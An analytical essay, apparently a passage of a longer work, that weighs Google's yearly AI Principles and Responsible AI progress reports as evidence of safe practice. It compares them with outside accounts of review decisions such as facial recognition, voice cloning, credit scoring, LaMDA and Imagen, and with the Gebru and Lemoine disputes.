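# Google's Yearly AI Principles and Responsible AI Progress Reports as Safety Disclosure

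## The yearly reports and what a safety disclosure has to show

Roughly once a year since 2019, Google has published a report on how it applies its AI Principles, the commitments on developing and using artificial intelligence that it issued in June 2018. It describes how it trains its staff, which internal bodies review new products and research, what tools its researchers have released and, in some years, what reviewers decided about a particular product. The early reports deal mostly with fairness, privacy and misuse, while the later ones also cover the most capable general-purpose models and the severe harm they might do. Google writes all the reports itself, so a reader who wants to know how safely it works has to decide how much of each report is evidence and how much is public relations.

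### The AI Principles of 2018

According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the company began researching algorithmic fairness in 2014, started a company-wide initiative on fairness in machine learning in 2016, and in 2017 began drafting the ethical charter that became the AI Principles. This account omits Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement. Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and published the Principles days later. Both explanations of the Principles' origin can be true, since a charter may well have been in draft already, but the protest better explains when Google published them.

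The Principles set seven objectives for AI. It should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, have privacy designed into it, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other six. Google added four "applications we will not pursue": technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies made mainly to injure people; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google could still proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which weakens the first ban. The fuller text in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) also includes a notice that the list may evolve. Google dropped the list when it rewrote the Principles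 in February 2025.

### The editions

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, the first in the series, is twenty pages long. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) and the 2021 edition are about the same length, while Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) and the 2023 report are roughly twice as long. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), which Google calls a paper, is instead organized by four phases of development (research, design, govern, share). Google returned to the yearly format with the much shorter and retitled *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). The latest edition is Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

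| Title | Published | Pages | Signed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month update (forerunner) | About December 2018 | Blog post | n/a |
| *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* | Undated; one year after June 2018 | 20 | Nobody |
| *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* | Undated; newest research listed is from October 2020 | 22 | Nobody |
| *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* | Undated; newest event is from November 2021 | 18 | Nobody |
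| *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* | Undated; newest event is from December 2022 | 43 | Nobody |
| *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* | Undated; newest event is from December 2023 | 49 | Nobody |
| *End-to-end responsibility* | May 2024 (cover date) | 23 | Laurie Richardson |
| *Responsible AI Progress Report* | February 2025 | 17 | Laurie Richardson |
| *Progress Report* | February 2026 | 16 | Laurie Richardson |

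Google calls the 2023 report the fifth edition, which is correct only if the series starts in 2019 and excludes the six-month post. Google confirmed this count in May 2024, when it wrote that it had published an annual report for five years. It has not numbered any edition since. If the May 2024 paper counts as an edition, there is one for each year from 2019 to 2026, and the February 2026 report is the eighth. Otherwise, that report is the seventh, and more than a year passed between the fifth and sixth.

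No individual signed the first five editions. Richardson, who signs the forewords to the last three, is Google's vice president for trust and safety, the work of keeping abuse and harmful content off a service. Her signature on a foreword does not certify that the report's contents are accurate.

Google publishes the series by choice. In the 2023 report, it presents the series as a way for others to learn from its experience. The AI safety commitments it joined at the White House in July 2023 were also voluntary. Lawmakers have since begun to require some disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must document their general-purpose models, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Neither law requires a yearly company-wide report or specifies its contents, so Google can drop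 a figure or a whole topic from one edition to the next without breaking a reporting rule. False statements of fact are riskier, because general laws against deceiving consumers and investors also cover voluntary statements.

### Reviews, and some terms

An AI Principles review is Google's assessment of a project, model, dataset or deal against the Principles. Google described three levels of review, all internal, in 2021 and again in 2022. Product teams make up the lowest level, with their own specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety. Above them are specialist review bodies, including the central Responsible Innovation team, committees for cloud computing, hardware and health, and a council that checks every project for privacy problems. Google founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 with half a dozen full-time employees and moved it into its compliance office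 in 2022. One of the cloud committees consists of four senior executives who must all agree before a custom AI deal can go ahead. At the top is the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior executives from Google's product, research and business sides. It decides escalated and precedent-setting cases, can stop a product, and makes policy for several product areas at once.

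Google explained in 2020 that any employee could ask for a review. The central team also searched the pipeline of research and customer deals for risky projects. Reviewers compared each case with earlier ones and asked the project team to make changes. By 2022, a review could end in approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework.

Frontier risk means the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as through help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or loss of human control. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, first published its protocol for detecting and mitigating such risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The protocol is built around Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose severe risk without mitigation. In the February 2026 report, Google describes a new level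 for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to manipulate users systematically and substantially in direct conversation. Because the levels are defined by risk without mitigation, Google may still release a model that crosses one if it judges that the safeguards are enough.

A model card is a short public document on one model's intended use, limits and evaluation results. Google researchers proposed the format in a 2019 paper, and Google likens it to a nutrition label. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team (CART), for example, looks for ways to make products generate harmful content. Google distinguishes red teaming from evaluations, which mainly measure known risks, while red teamers also look for unknown ones. Others may be able to compare evaluation scores, but a reported number of red-teaming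 exercises is harder to interpret because one exercise could take an afternoon or a month.

### Five questions for a claim

Much of the text in these reports consists of statements about Google's own conduct. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Is the claim specific enough to be false? In February 2026 Google wrote that expert reviewers confirm that AI launches meet "rigorous responsibility standards". It is hard to think of an event that would refute this, because the sentence does not identify the standards or how strict they are. Compare a claim from 2020 about Face Match, the facial recognition feature of a home display called the Nest Hub Max. Google wrote that after setup the feature sends no video or images to the company, and a single upload would prove that wrong. Some claims look more specific than they are. Google ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted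 norms" in 2018, yet Google was still exploring in 2022 what a relevant international norm was.

2. Does a count state its period and what it counts? Google reported in 2021 that it had published more than 500 papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018. In May 2024 Google gave the number of its papers on "Responsible AI" since 2012 as more than 300. The longer period has the smaller number. Presumably Google drew the category more narrowly the second time, and both figures may be accurate, but nobody can use them to tell whether this research grew or shrank. Nine months later Google gave "more than 300" again, this time with no starting date.

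3. Are unfavourable outcomes reported? A decision not to launch something is only a partial answer, since it makes the reviewers look careful. A failed test counts for more, as does a product that Google withdrew after launch or a harm that its reviewers missed. In the 2022 update Google disclosed that its image generator Imagen, which it had not released to the public, leaned towards depicting people with lighter skin. That is a real defect, although one that also served to justify holding the model back. In the February 2025 report, by contrast, Google wrote that safety results for its Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download, were within acceptable thresholds. It did not state the thresholds there.

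4. Can an outsider check it? Anyone with a home network can measure how much data a Nest Hub Max uploads. Most claims about internal reviews offer no such opening. At the end of the 2023 report Google described its overall model safety strategy and its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content, as highly confidential. It gave two reasons, the safety of users and the need to stay competitive. The safety reason has some force, since a full description of a filter would help people who want to get past it. A company can still let a named outsider see the material. Google names several who examined its Gemini 3 model, among them the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the testing firm Apollo Research. That gives a reader somewhere to look for a second account, though Google's report does not include their findings.

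5. Could a company that had not done the work have published the same sentence? This is the most general of the five, and it has an exact form.

### The last question as a likelihood ratio

Call the thing a reader wants to know about "the practice": say, that a company tests every new model for help with biological weapons before release. Before opening the report, the reader has some prior odds that the practice exists. After reading a statement, the reader should hold these posterior odds:

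posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | practice) / P(statement | no practice)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a company that does the testing would publish the statement, divided by the probability that a company that doesn't do the testing would publish it. If the ratio is 1, the statement should not change the reader's mind, even if it is true.

The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe Google or any other real company. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to test its models rigorously or not, which is odds of 1 to 1, and then reads its statement "We test our models rigorously." If 95 percent of companies that test rigorously would publish that sentence, and 90 percent of those that don't would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The reader's probability that the company tests rigorously rises from 50 to 51 percent.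 Suppose the company instead publishes its test questions, each model's score, and the name of a model it delayed because of a bad result. Perhaps 30 percent of companies that test rigorously would publish this much, and 2 percent of the others would take the trouble and legal risk of making it all up. The ratio is then 15, and the probability rises from 50 to about 94 percent.

The four earlier questions all concern the denominator. Detail, defined counts, bad news and outside access make a statement harder to fake, or at least make faking it more damaging if someone finds out. Nobody can estimate the percentages precisely, but rough guesses are enough to tell a ratio near 1 from a ratio near 15.

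Not publishing the detailed account is also evidence, but weaker. In the same invented case, 70 percent of companies with the practice would not publish it, against 98 percent of those without the practice. Without the account, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71, and the probability that the company has the practice falls from 50 to 42 percent. Many careful companies would keep such material private, so its absence should lower a reader's confidence only a little.

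Adding more vague statements does not help much either. Ten sentences as weak as "We test our models rigorously" would together have a ratio of about 1.7 if they were independent evidence. But they are not independent, because one communications department can write all ten regardless of what the engineers did.

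## 2018 to 2020: the first updates and their account of review decisions

Google first described its AI Principles reviews in December 2018, six months after it published the Principles, in a blog post by Kent Walker, its head of global affairs. The post set out a review structure and named a few early results, including a product Google had decided not to sell. The 2019 and 2020 reports are longer and describe six more cases between them. These cases are the most informative part of the early series because readers can compare several of them with a research paper or an outside assessment.

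### How a review worked

In 2018 a group of senior experts from across Alphabet (Google's parent company) supported the Responsible Innovation team and the executive council. The team included user researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Reviewers estimated the scale, severity and likelihood of a project's best and worst outcomes. Google described almost the same structure in 2019 but did not explain how a project reached the team.

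In 2020, Google described how its reviews worked. It wrote that any employee could ask for a review and that reviewers worked through problems with the project team over several rounds. Leaders then signed off the agreed changes, which became part of the product's development plan. The reviewers' outside references included Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's corruption index. Both score countries, so presumably reviewers considered where a customer would use a system as well as what it did. Google did not make clear whether reviews were compulsory. It wrote that teams in sensitive fields "can work with" the central reviewers, but also that some higher-risk projects "should require" a formal review.

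Google gave more figures for training. By December 2018, more than 100 employees had tried an ethics course based on materials from Santa Clara University. By the 2019 report, about 200 had taken it in person, including over fifty senior leaders, and Google wanted thousands to take an online version by the end of that year. In a mid-2020 blog post, Google said "800+" employees had taken its tech ethics training, so it seems to have missed the target by a wide margin. Neither that post nor the 2020 report mentions the target. Both give more space to a newer course on spotting and escalating AI Principles problems, which more than 10,000 employees had taken by the time of the 2020 report. Attendance is weak evidence, and Google didn't report how many reviews trained employees later requested, which would have been more informative.

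### Facial recognition

Google announced its best-known early decision a few days before the six-month update, writing that its cloud business, "unlike some other companies", would not offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs "before working through important technology and policy ...". Such an interface would let a customer's own software use Google's service to try to identify anyone whose photograph the customer held.

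Google described the risk only as abuse and harmful outcomes. The ACLU (2018), a civil liberties group, was more specific. It worried that police and immigration authorities would use facial recognition for surveillance, and it called Google's decision "a strong first step". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out in its news summary *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech* that Walker had not specified the open questions. He also had not said whether Google would refuse police and military customers. People outside the company therefore could not tell what would count as working through the questions.

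Google's later accounts made the decision sound more settled and older than it was. By mid-2020, less than two years after announcing a postponement, Google was calling itself the first major company to have decided, "several years ago", not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. In the 2020 report, Google also disclosed a 2018 decision to offer facial recognition in certain narrow situations, which is missing from the six-month update.

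Even so, this is good evidence of restraint. Customers could see whether the product was on sale, and according to the 2020 report, companies in several sectors had asked for it, so Google gave up some business. It is weaker evidence that the review process worked, because Google had just been through the Maven protests and might have stayed out of this market to avoid more of them, even without any reviewers.

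### Lip reading

Visual speech recognition means working out what people are saying from silent video. Walker covered the case in one sentence of his update, writing that Google modified the research to outline its "assistive benefits as well as model limitations that minimize the potential for misuse". He did not name the misuse, but the most obvious one is eavesdropping on people from a distance.

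Walker did not name the paper either, but the description fits *Large-Scale Visual Speech Recognition* (Shillingford, Assael and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at Google and DeepMind. They trained a system on 3,886 hours of YouTube clips of people talking. Its word error rate was 40.9 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for professional lip readers given some context. The first public version, from July 2018, already contains both elements Walker mentioned. The researchers say their motive is to help people with speech impairments, and they write that "by design" the model works well only on high-quality video of someone facing the camera within a certain distance. The press also reported the medical purpose, for example Metz in *Efforts to acknowledge the risks of new AI technology*. Since no earlier draft is public, outsiders cannot tell which passages the reviewers asked for.

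"Minimize" also looks too strong. Shillingford and colleagues trained the system only on faces within 30 degrees of the camera, but tested it on recorded talks that included faces turned up to 90 degrees away. The error rate rose to 55.1 percent, still slightly lower than the best earlier system's. The limits also apply only to that trained model, so someone else could use the same method on different footage. Judging by the public record, the review changed how the researchers presented their work but probably made little difference to how someone could misuse it.

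### Synthetic speech

The 2019 report describes its text-to-speech case in much more detail. Researchers had found a way to train a speech system once and then adapt it to a new person's voice with very little data. The reviewers asked whether publishing the paper could cause overall harm, or unfair bias if the system copied some accents or ages more easily than others. They saw a benefit for people who had lost their voices, but also saw that someone could use the system to deceive people by imitating a particular person, or to get past a security system that recognises voices.

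Google concluded that the potential for misuse was limited, mainly because the method needed high-quality recordings, not arbitrary audio from the internet, and because listeners could still tell the copies from the real voice. It therefore approved the paper but did not plan to release the code or the models.

*Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech* (Chen, Assael and colleagues, 2018) supports this reasoning only in part. The researchers asked people to rate how similar two clips sounded, from 1 to 5. On one set of recordings, pairs of real clips from the same speaker scored 4.59, while a real clip paired with the best imitation scored 3.97. The researchers inferred that people can still hear the difference, although they had not asked anyone to pick out the fake. They also tested the clips on a speaker verification system, which checks whether a voice belongs to a given person. It scored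 0.56 at separating real clips from imitations on the same recordings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The imitations therefore fooled the kind of system that guards a voice-activated lock. Google named that danger in its report but responded with the finding about human listeners and omitted the speaker verification result.

Chen and colleagues did not test noisy recordings such as internet audio. They called this an open research problem, which was a reason to expect difficulty at the time but not to expect it to last.

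Other text-to-speech projects followed, and reviewers escalated several of them to the senior executives, who set a company-wide policy. According to the mid-2020 blog post, Google's products could use the technology, but only with the user's consent and with privacy and security measures on the device. The executives did not approve open-sourcing the models, because of the risk of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or videos of real people) and disinformation. Google gave its Cloud Text-to-Speech service as an example of the policy in practice, but did not explain how a cloud service meets a condition about the user's device.

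### Celebrity Recognition

Google did allow some narrow uses of facial recognition, including a tool for media companies to search their archives for famous people. The main risk was that customers would use it for surveillance. While the tool was still in development, Google commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit that advises companies.

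The published summary, BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), covers many risks besides surveillance. BSR noted that there is no agreed definition of a celebrity, that the database might include children, and that famous people face harassment on a scale most private individuals never do. It also expected governments to demand that media companies remove footage of particular people once officials knew the companies could find it.

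Google wrote in the 2020 report that the product team had adopted BSR's recommendations. For the main ones there is a second account. Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019), in *Google’s Human Rights by Design*, wrote on BSR's behalf that Google had adopted four measures before launch:

- terms that limit the tool to professionally filmed material
- a database restricted to people whose profession involves seeking public attention
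- a way for celebrities to opt out
- vetting of customers

BSR's summary warns that Google has little insight into what customers do with the tool and would struggle to notice if they broke the terms, a caveat Google did not repeat. BSR therefore recommended regular feedback sessions, guidance and training for customers. Neither Google's report nor BSR's article lists these among the adopted measures. Google paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not look at performance data, so the claim of "extensive fairness testing" in the 2020 report relies on Google's own account.

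### The remaining cases

The other four cases are less substantial. In 2019 Google described Cloud AI Hub, a site where organizations could share trained models. Google could not check everything that others might upload, so it launched the site with terms of service, a promise to remove problematic content, and plans to let users rate and discuss the models. Google also described how its translation service began to offer both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that does not specify gender. The translation case reads more like an engineering fix than a review.

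According to the 2020 report, Face Match on the Nest Hub Max had several privacy safeguards, including being off by default and letting users delete their face data at any time. Google tested the feature for gender and skin-tone bias over several rounds but published no results. In the last case, a Google researcher working with the University of California, Berkeley, found five ways to get fake images past a deepfake detector and asked for a review before publishing. The reviewers approved the paper because it would help people build better detectors, but withheld the model.

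### What the cases add to the Principles

A reader could not predict from the Principles alone whether Google would publish a method for copying voices. But a reader could infer a rule of thumb from the speech and deepfake cases, that Google publishes the method and withholds the model. The reader could then use this rule to predict the next decision, and would know it had changed if Google later released such a model.

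The cases also suggest that the reviews really took place, though not that the reviewers were strict. BSR dealt directly with Google's product and AI Principles teams and published its own account. In the speech case, the paper was published before the report and already argues, in its last paragraph, that the need for high-quality data is a barrier to misuse, so a communications department is unlikely to have invented that reasoning afterwards.

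These six cases are a poor guide to how strict the reviews were, because Google chose them from hundreds and all six ended in a launch or a publication. The only outright refusal in the early accounts is the facial recognition API. Google also did not publish an outside assessment for every product that might seem to need one. In the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices* (2024), investors noted that Google had published a summary of an assessment for a celebrity recognition tool, and argued that its targeted advertising, which affects billions of people, deserved the same scrutiny.

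### The external council

Google had also promised an external advisory group in the six-month update. Walker (2019) announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, naming it the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions.

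One council member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on 30 March, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* (Becker's Hospital Review). Fortune (2019) reported that a group of employees published an open letter on 1 April calling for the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over what they described as her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it, according to *Worker Power Wins* (Common Dreams, 2019). Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

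The 2019 report, published about two months later, covers the episode in one paragraph and does not name the council. Google wrote that it had "considered" an external council and that problems became clear after it "announced the plan". This is misleading, because Walker had described the council as established and named its members. The paragraph also omits James, the petition, the resignation and the dates, so a reader who had missed the news would not learn of the protest.

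Yet the same paragraph contains an admission missing from the April statement, that Google had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed, what its role was, or how the company would use its advice. These were failures in Google's own preparation. Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the report, does not mention the council, although it has a passage on engaging with outsiders.

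Google did not replace the council with anything similar in this period. In 2020 it started the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, where academics and leaders of community groups discuss AI ethics with the company every quarter. Google wrote that these discussions help shape its decisions, but it did not give the group the council's task of considering the hardest cases.

### What "safety" meant

For its 2019 report, Google listed 79 papers on "AI ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy, and security", and it used the same categories in 2020 for more than 200 papers and articles. Neither count had a separate category for safety, although safety is one of the objectives in the Principles. The work closest to safety is mostly about robustness, meaning whether a system still works when somebody tampers with its input. Many of the listed papers deal with adversarial examples, which are images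 or sounds altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model produce the wrong output. A few titles mention safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing damage in the process, and one of these papers is about recommending content.

The lists of papers include research on language models' biases against people with disabilities, their tendency to memorize private data, and ways to steal a model by sending it queries. But neither report discusses severe harm from general-purpose models. Google did not describe any test of whether a model could help someone with weapons or hacking, or any plan for a system that escapes human control. The harmful uses in the cases it describes all involve people misusing narrow systems, for example to fake a voice or identify a face.

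The models of 2019 and 2020 were too weak for most such tests to find much, so it would be unfair to read this as concealment. But the subject was already known. In 2016, Google researchers had co-written a widely read paper on accidents in AI systems, and in February 2019, OpenAI had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

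## 2021 and 2022: decisions on language models, credit and image generation

Several cases in the 2021 and 2022 reports ended with Google holding a product back, unlike the six from 2019 and 2020. Google also explained its reasons in more detail in these two reports than in any other edition. During the same two years, it fought publicly with several critics on its staff but wrote very little about those disputes.

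### Creditworthiness

Google wrote in the 2021 report that it had regarded credit as an area of concern for unfair algorithms since 2017. In 2019 the committee that reviews products for Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other companies, considered software that Google might sell to lenders to predict who will repay a loan. It decided that a product built with the technology and data of the time could lead to worse outcomes for people of a particular race or gender, even if nobody intended this. The committee reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

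Another Cloud committee reviews custom projects for individual customers. In 2020 it considered several proposals involving creditworthiness and turned down many of them. Google Cloud then paused all development of custom AI for creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks enough, and the pause was still in force in late 2021.

Google executives told Reuters about one of these refusals a few months before the report came out. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), the Reuters story as published by Euronews, describes a request from a financial firm in September 2020. After weeks of discussion, the committee, known inside Google as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project. It reasoned that software trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. Google had expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it.

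The two accounts agree on the main points, though both come from Google. They differ on who decided. The article describes a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while the report describes one of four senior executives who must all agree. Perhaps the four decide and the others advise, or perhaps Google changed the committee in between. The difference matters because 20 people from different professions are probably harder to persuade than four executives.

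The pause also covers only custom projects, so it would not by itself stop a bank from building a credit model with the general tools that Google sells to everyone. Google referred to "many" proposals rather than all of them, and did not explain what happened to the others. Still, this is one of the better pieces of evidence in the series, because Google gave up possible revenue and provided dates, a reason and a policy that its own sales staff could recognise as true or false. Google may also have wanted to avoid trouble under discrimination law, in which case the cautious choice also served its own interests.

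### Refusals that Google left out

The 2021 report leaves out much of what reviewers stopped. According to Euronews, in 2020 the ATRC, Google's top review body, held back new services for reading people's emotions, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. In the report, Google said only that it was seeing more reviews of such technology.

Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, reports that Google also turned down a customer who wanted software to judge support-centre callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice. Google declined because of the risk of racial or ethnic bias. It was also wary of building a system to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment, since a manager might use it against union organisers, or a government against dissidents.

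In a mid-2021 blog post, Google said that reviewers had decided not to release models that generate photorealistic faces, because of the risk of deepfakes. Google had also withheld its models in the earlier speech and deepfake cases.

The yearly report probably left these decisions out because nobody was trying to compile a full record. Avoiding embarrassment can't have been the reason, since most of them would have made Google look careful. The emotion case is less flattering in one respect. Google released a service in 2015 that sorted photographs of people into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, and it stayed available for about three years after the company set up its reviews before a Cloud committee started to review it in 2021.

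### The ruling on language models

A large language model is trained on huge amounts of text to predict missing or following words, and in the process develops more general skills such as answering questions and summarising documents. In 2021 the ATRC considered whether Google should keep developing such models. Google reported in a single sentence that research could continue "cautiously", but that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review.

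This was the first decision in the series about a whole class of general-purpose models. The word "cautiously" has little content, since almost any research programme could claim to be cautious. The condition on launches is more useful because it made a review compulsory, and staff would know if a team had skipped one. Elsewhere in the report, Google wrote that it encouraged employees to use the review process.

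But the ruling required only a review. Google did not explain what a model had to do to pass, how large a "large" model was, or whether adding one to an existing product counted as a launch. The last question mattered because Google's language model BERT already helped to run Search, and the company was preparing to add a newer model, MUM. In the report, Google described how the Search team was checking MUM's effect on the quality of results but did not mention an AI Principles review, so outsiders could not tell whether there had been one.

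### Timnit Gebru's departure

Google wrote in the same report that "a prominent researcher left Google in the past year", and listed changes it made afterwards. The researcher was Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Google did not name her or mention that the dispute was about a paper on large language models.

Gebru had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises its four main concerns. Training the models uses a lot of energy and money. The training text is too vast for anyone to check for racist or sexist language. Work on ever larger models draws effort away from other approaches. The models write so fluently that people can use them to deceive others. According to Simonite's *What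 Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), the paper contained no new experiments, and one academic who read it after submission found it "middle of the road".

In November 2020 an executive told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. In an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing. Google would not tell her who objected. Her manager could read the criticisms aloud to her but not give her the document.

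Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. She said she would otherwise leave after preparing her team. Google refused and ended her employment immediately, citing her email to colleagues as a further reason. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says she was fired.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email that Platformer also printed. He wrote that the paper was shared one day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and was submitted without waiting for comments. He added that it fell below Google's standard because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased.

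The complaint about timing is plausible, though Dean conceded in his email that somebody at Google approved the submission. The complaint about quality is weaker, since the paper had 128 references and the conference accepted it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Missing references are an odd reason to withdraw a paper, since authors can add them.

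Google had a commercial interest in language models. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to*, points out that BERT supported Search and gave customers a reason to rent Google's computers. This interest may have influenced the decision, but its existence does not prove that it did. Simonite could not establish who had made the decision or why, and reports other explanations, including rivalry between Google's ethics teams and Gebru's earlier conflicts with management.

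By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google finished an internal inquiry on 19 February 2021 but would not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), although Dean apologised for how the company had handled the matter. Google fired Mitchell the same day, accusing her of taking confidential documents out of the company. A source cited in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) said she had been searching for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru.

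What Google wrote in the 2021 report is mostly accurate. The word "left" fits both versions of Gebru's exit. The new checks on sensitive departures and the doubling of retention staff match Dean's February memo, as described in a CNN story carried by the local broadcaster KTVZ. But Google mentioned the loss of only one of the team's two leaders, and omitted the paper, the petition and the inquiry.

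Its description of the new rules for research is also too favourable. Google wrote that it had updated its review process "to increase consistency and transparency". A Google source told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. This may well make reviews more consistent, but it also gives people with a stake in a product more influence over research critical of it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, had already complained that company lawyers changed another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported.

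This dispute has another link to the ruling on language models. Before the conflict, Gebru had told Marian Croak, a member of the ATRC, about her paper, and Croak had asked for a copy. Croak later took charge of Google's combined responsible AI teams, and the council made its ruling in 2021. It is not publicly known whether the council's members ever read the paper.

### LaMDA

LaMDA, a language model that Google built for conversation, was the first prominent test of the new rule. Google wrote in the 2022 report that LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews. The ATRC reviewed it twice that year and prioritized testing and safeguards over a quick release. Meanwhile, Google let some outsiders try LaMDA in the AI Test Kitchen, a website for experimental applications.

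People outside Google could see that it was holding LaMDA back from general release. The number of reviews is less informative because Google did not explain what each review covered or what the reviewers asked for. They could have looked at eleven different uses or kept sending the same one back. The number had not changed since July, when a company statement in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* also reported eleven reviews. Either nobody had reviewed LaMDA again in about five months or Google had reused an old figure.

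Google also did not publish the test results that the ATRC saw or the level of safety that would have changed its decision, so the decision is hard to use as a precedent. When Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023, readers of the report could not tell whether LaMDA had improved enough to meet the council's standard or the council had lowered it.

### Blake Lemoine

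In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient. He had first presented his evidence inside the company. According to Fortune (2022), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, rejected it. A Google spokesperson said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns "per our AI principles" and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". Google put Lemoine on leave and fired him on 22 July. *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (Kantrowitz, 2022) first reported the firing.

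The text of the 2022 report mentions neither Lemoine nor sentience. It comes closest when it refers to "valid concerns about fairness, factuality, and anthropomorphization". Google explains anthropomorphization as the human tendency to see human traits in objects. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Google had accused Lemoine, one of its own engineers, of "anthropomorphizing" conversational models, but the report presents this only as a risk for users in general.

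Many AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, so Google was not hiding a finding that most experts would have accepted. The omission is still a loss because, by its own account, Google had assessed an employee's concern about a model under the AI Principles, and these reports exist to describe such cases. Google could have explained who did the assessment, what they counted as evidence for or against sentience, and how another employee could raise a similar concern. Lemoine also claimed that LaMDA was biased, and Google again replied, according to Fortune (2022), that the model had been through eleven reviews.

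### Imagen and Parti

Imagen and Parti generate pictures from written descriptions. The 2022 report's case study of both gives the series' most detailed account of reviewers and researchers adjusting a restriction.

Google at first banned all generated pictures of people, even in tests by its own staff. Reviewers worried about deepfakes, pornography, violent scenes and harmful stereotypes. As more employees tried the models, they complained about the ban, especially because similar models from other companies could draw people. The researchers therefore looked for a safe way to relax the ban.

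Google generated 20,000 images of human faces and ran them through existing image classifiers to see whether a classifier could pick out photorealistic faces, which viewers might mistake for a real person, and block only those. Google reported that an existing face classifier "works well even on generated imagery". It then narrowed the ban so that testers could generate people as long as the picture contained no photorealistic face.

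Google wrote that the filter "works well" but did not report how often it lets realistic faces through or blocks harmless cartoons. If the classifier missed 1 percent of 20,000 realistic faces, 200 would get through, and at 10 percent it would be 2,000. By contrast, in another case study in the same report, Google wrote that a translation model that takes account of surrounding sentences made 67 percent fewer gender errors than earlier models. It also published the dataset behind that figure, which gives readers a way to check it.

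The filter also did not address stereotypes. Besides the bias towards lighter skin, Google found that Imagen tended to depict professions in line with Western gender stereotypes, and that even its images of objects and events showed social and cultural biases. People comparing images rated Imagen's much less favourably when the images contained people. Google called its assessments of bias small and preliminary, and decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

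Few companies would volunteer this many faults in a model they hoped to sell, and the sequence is too specific and untidy to be generic publicity. The reviewers also became slightly less cautious after users complained, but only once the researchers had some data. Google did not say how much bias would be acceptable for release or who would decide.

### How Google calculated risk

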